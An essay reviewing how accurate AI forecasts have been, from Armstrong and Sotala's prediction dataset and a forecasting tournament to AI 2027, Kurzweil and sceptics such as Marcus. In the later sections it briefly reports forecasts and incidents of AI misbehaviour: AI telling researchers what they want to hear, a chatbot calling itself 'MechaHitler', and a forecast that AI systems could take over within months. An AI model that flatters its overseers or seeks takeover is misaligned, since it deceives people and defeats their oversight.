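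Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive around the time they die. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the predictor's estimated death. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before each estimated death to thirty years after, about 17% would have come that close by chance.

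Wishful thinkers should also predict shorter waits as they get older, because a 70-year-old probably can't wait fifty years for immortality, while a 30-year-old can. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between age and the predicted wait for human-level AI. But human-level AI wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying, so wishful thinking might still affect predictions about copying minds, which were Maes's subject.

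Armstrong and Sotala found a different bias, toward dates 16 to 25 years away. Just over a third of the predictions fell in that range, which is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important and late enough that few people will remember the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

The paper became best known for another result, that experts' dates were no different from anyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. One column recorded how each prediction was justified, but they had read it as showing who was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and others were counted as both experts and non-experts. When AI Impacts and Armstrong sorted the predictions by occupation instead, 54% of those by researchers working on artificial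 general intelligence gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people outside both AI and futurism. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeated the mistaken result a decade later.

Researchers who work on general AI may expect it sooner because they know more, or they may have chosen the work because they expected it soon. We can't tell which from a list of predicted dates. Believers' mistakes are also easier to find in such a list than sceptics', because a prediction that AI will arrive by 1990 can be checked once that year has passed, while nobody can show that a prediction of another century was too long until somebody builds it.

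### The tournament

In a fairer test, people with different views would answer the same questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about humanity's survival, especially about the risk from AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side had materially changed the other's mind after four months of discussion.

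By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
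| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters more so. On each question, the experts had given the right answer between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. The four results aren't independent, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them. Counting them as a single surprise favours the experts by only about three to one, whereas multiplying the four ratios, as if the results were independent, would favour them by about 65 to 1.

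Across the resolved questions on all subjects, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and a typical member of either group did no better than simply predicting no change. That prediction worked well for climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters seem to assume that new technology will disappoint, which is usually sensible but was a mistake about AI.

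The institute also divided participants into four groups by their short-term accuracy and compared their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. People who worried about extinction were about as accurate at short-term forecasting as people who didn't. Most of the questions weren't about AI, so the comparison could have missed a link between worrying about AI and being right about it.

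Neither group in the tournament was chosen for its view of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky does believe in one, and in early 2022 he put the chance of a gold-medal performance by 2025 at 16% or more. Paul Christiano, who also believes in one but expected smoother progress, put it at 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was the closest of these, but it was still far too low.

### Dates from the believers

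Kurzweil's main predictions are for dates still in the future. In one, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects AI to match people at anything they can do in 2029. He will almost certainly be wrong if that includes manual work such as plumbing.

Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is doing better. It once sounded outrageous but now looks reasonable. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time, though Kurzweil had in mind a longer and harder test.

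Ray Kurzweil's older predictions are easier to check. In 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he described the world of 2009 in detail. He later judged 86% of these predictions correct or essentially correct. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined the same book, and the volunteers who helped check its predictions judged them much more harshly than he did.

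Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made forecasts in *AI 2027* that could be checked much sooner. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which automates its coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence before the year ends. Seven months after publication, they added a note saying 2027 had been the single most likely year and their medians were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for AI that codes better than any human was 2030, three years after the scenario's date.

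In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, something due a year after publication would take about eighteen months. The project had expected the best AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, however. The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging, since the median pace across the individual predictions was 84%.

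They have changed their minds several times since then. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, gave even odds that AI could replace a company's software engineers by late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved the date to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had moved it to November 2027.

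| Date of forecast | What Kokotajlo was dating | His median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | AI that can replace a company's software engineers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The same | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace its researchers | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The final change followed METR's investigation of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They had overestimated the speed of progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026.

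This record is good by the standards of the subject. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who studied the scenario before publication, expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. But a median that moves by two years in eight months isn't much help to anyone who needs to plan, and the latest change relies on evidence outsiders can't examine.

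The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, although the scenario predicted it would by mid-2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's security was also worse than OpenBrain's.

Tadepalli (2026) objected to the new forecast twelve days after it appeared, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had largely endorsed METR's findings, but thought people were reading too much into them. METR measured how fast AI was taking over AI research. If superintelligence will also need data from many other kinds of work, which may be slow to collect, METR's findings don't show how long that will take.

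Other believers have been less careful. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of predictions by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists Elon Musk as expecting artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. There is no agreed definition of the term, but Musk will probably be wrong under any demanding one, because METR found in October that AI still couldn't do the most important parts of training a model without people.

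### The wall that wasn't there

Sceptics were right about AI for most of its history. Most of the failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection date from before the AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes several such cycles of hope and disappointment and blames them partly on how little anyone understands intelligence. Her examples of technologies that had turned out much harder than many people expected are self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions.

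She was describing past delays and did not predict how long the rest would take. But OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and by 2026 conversational companions were so common that American states were passing laws about them. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Housekeeping robots are still rare, so her warning has held up best for manual work.

In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in an essay that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was "hitting a wall". The Olympiad result and the tournament's exam scores show that it wasn't, at least not then. Marcus can fairly reply that today's systems combine deep learning with other software, such as calculators and search engines, which is close to what he recommended.

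He made a more precise claim two months later, when he offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not manage three of five feats by the end of 2029:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

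Musk didn't take the bet. AI now does the last of these for some major new proofs, and it answers questions about novels well. Still, no robot can cook in a stranger's kitchen, and few human programmers can write 10,000 lines without a bug. Marcus could still win, but that looks less certain than it did.

The clearest comparison comes from August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better than it already was. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who takes an intelligence explosion seriously, assessed the same model that month in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). He admitted that the very fast progress he had thought possible for 2025, with AI completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by then, had not happened. But he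 also noted that the time horizon, the length of task AI could complete half the time, was growing about 50% faster than its historical rate. It had passed eight hours by early 2026.

Greenblatt's account was more accurate, partly because he used a measurement, while Newport relied more on people's impressions of the new model. A year later, Newport himself warned about AI agents that could break into other companies' computers, which would be hard to explain if AI had stopped improving.

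Some sceptical forecasts are still open. Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who foresaw the fall in solar prices, published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) on 27 September, a month before METR finished its work at Anthropic. METR's result counts somewhat against him, but one doubling in speed isn't an explosion. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's latest forecast that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

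### Why the score is uncertain

People remember forecasts that turn out well. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, and OpenAI hired him a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't notice the date might take the account for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Scott Alexander, who runs Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo may be unusually good at forecasting, but hundreds of people were making guesses about AI in 2021, and hardly anyone has gone back to check the dull or mistaken ones.

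Selection also affects which sceptics get quoted. Marcus writes often and clearly, so a search for sceptics who were wrong will turn up his essay on the wall. Someone who correctly expected moderate progress but never wrote about it can't be quoted.

Luck is hard to rule out as well. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people can often schedule, from progress that needs a new insight, which they usually can't. Their example of the second was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from 1859. A proof arrived in November 2026 with the help of AI. If someone had predicted that month five years earlier, we couldn't judge from that one success whether to trust their next date.

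Better evidence will arrive in 2030, when many more of the tournament's questions are resolved. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Even if he does, that will be little evidence about extinction, since someone can correctly predict what AI can do and still be wrong about whether it will hurt anyone.

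### Who saw the harm coming?

None of the four AI results in the tournament was about harm, but *AI 2027* included some forecasts of it. It correctly predicted that training AI to write code would also make it a good hacker, and that AI would often tell researchers what they wanted to hear. It also predicted that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user encouraged them. In July 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible counterexample, though users had provoked some of the behaviour.

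*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) made a broader prediction, that AI failures and malicious uses would grow more frequent and more severe in proportion to AI's capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at other companies fit this prediction well, although nobody has a way to measure whether the growth is proportional. The paper also predicted everyday failures, such as systematically biased hiring software and AI doctors that misdiagnose patients in ways a human doctor wouldn't. The same passage warned of a possible threat to humanity's existence, so concern about extinction didn't prevent attention to everyday harms.

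Believers have raised false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, though the danger did become real later, with better models.

The critics' best warnings were mostly about harms that had already begun. Lanier wrote about translators when their pay was already falling, and Cegłowski wrote about surveillance when Google was already selling microphones for the home. They were right to expect these problems to last, which is easier than foreseeing new ones. Some critics said the real threat was that AI would soon eliminate up to half of all jobs, but those forecasts have so far been no more accurate than the bolder predictions of superintelligence.

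Companion chatbots surprised almost everyone. People have no reason to ask what chatbots might do to a lonely teenager if they think machines are decades away from holding a conversation, and they may think the question too minor if they expect superintelligence.
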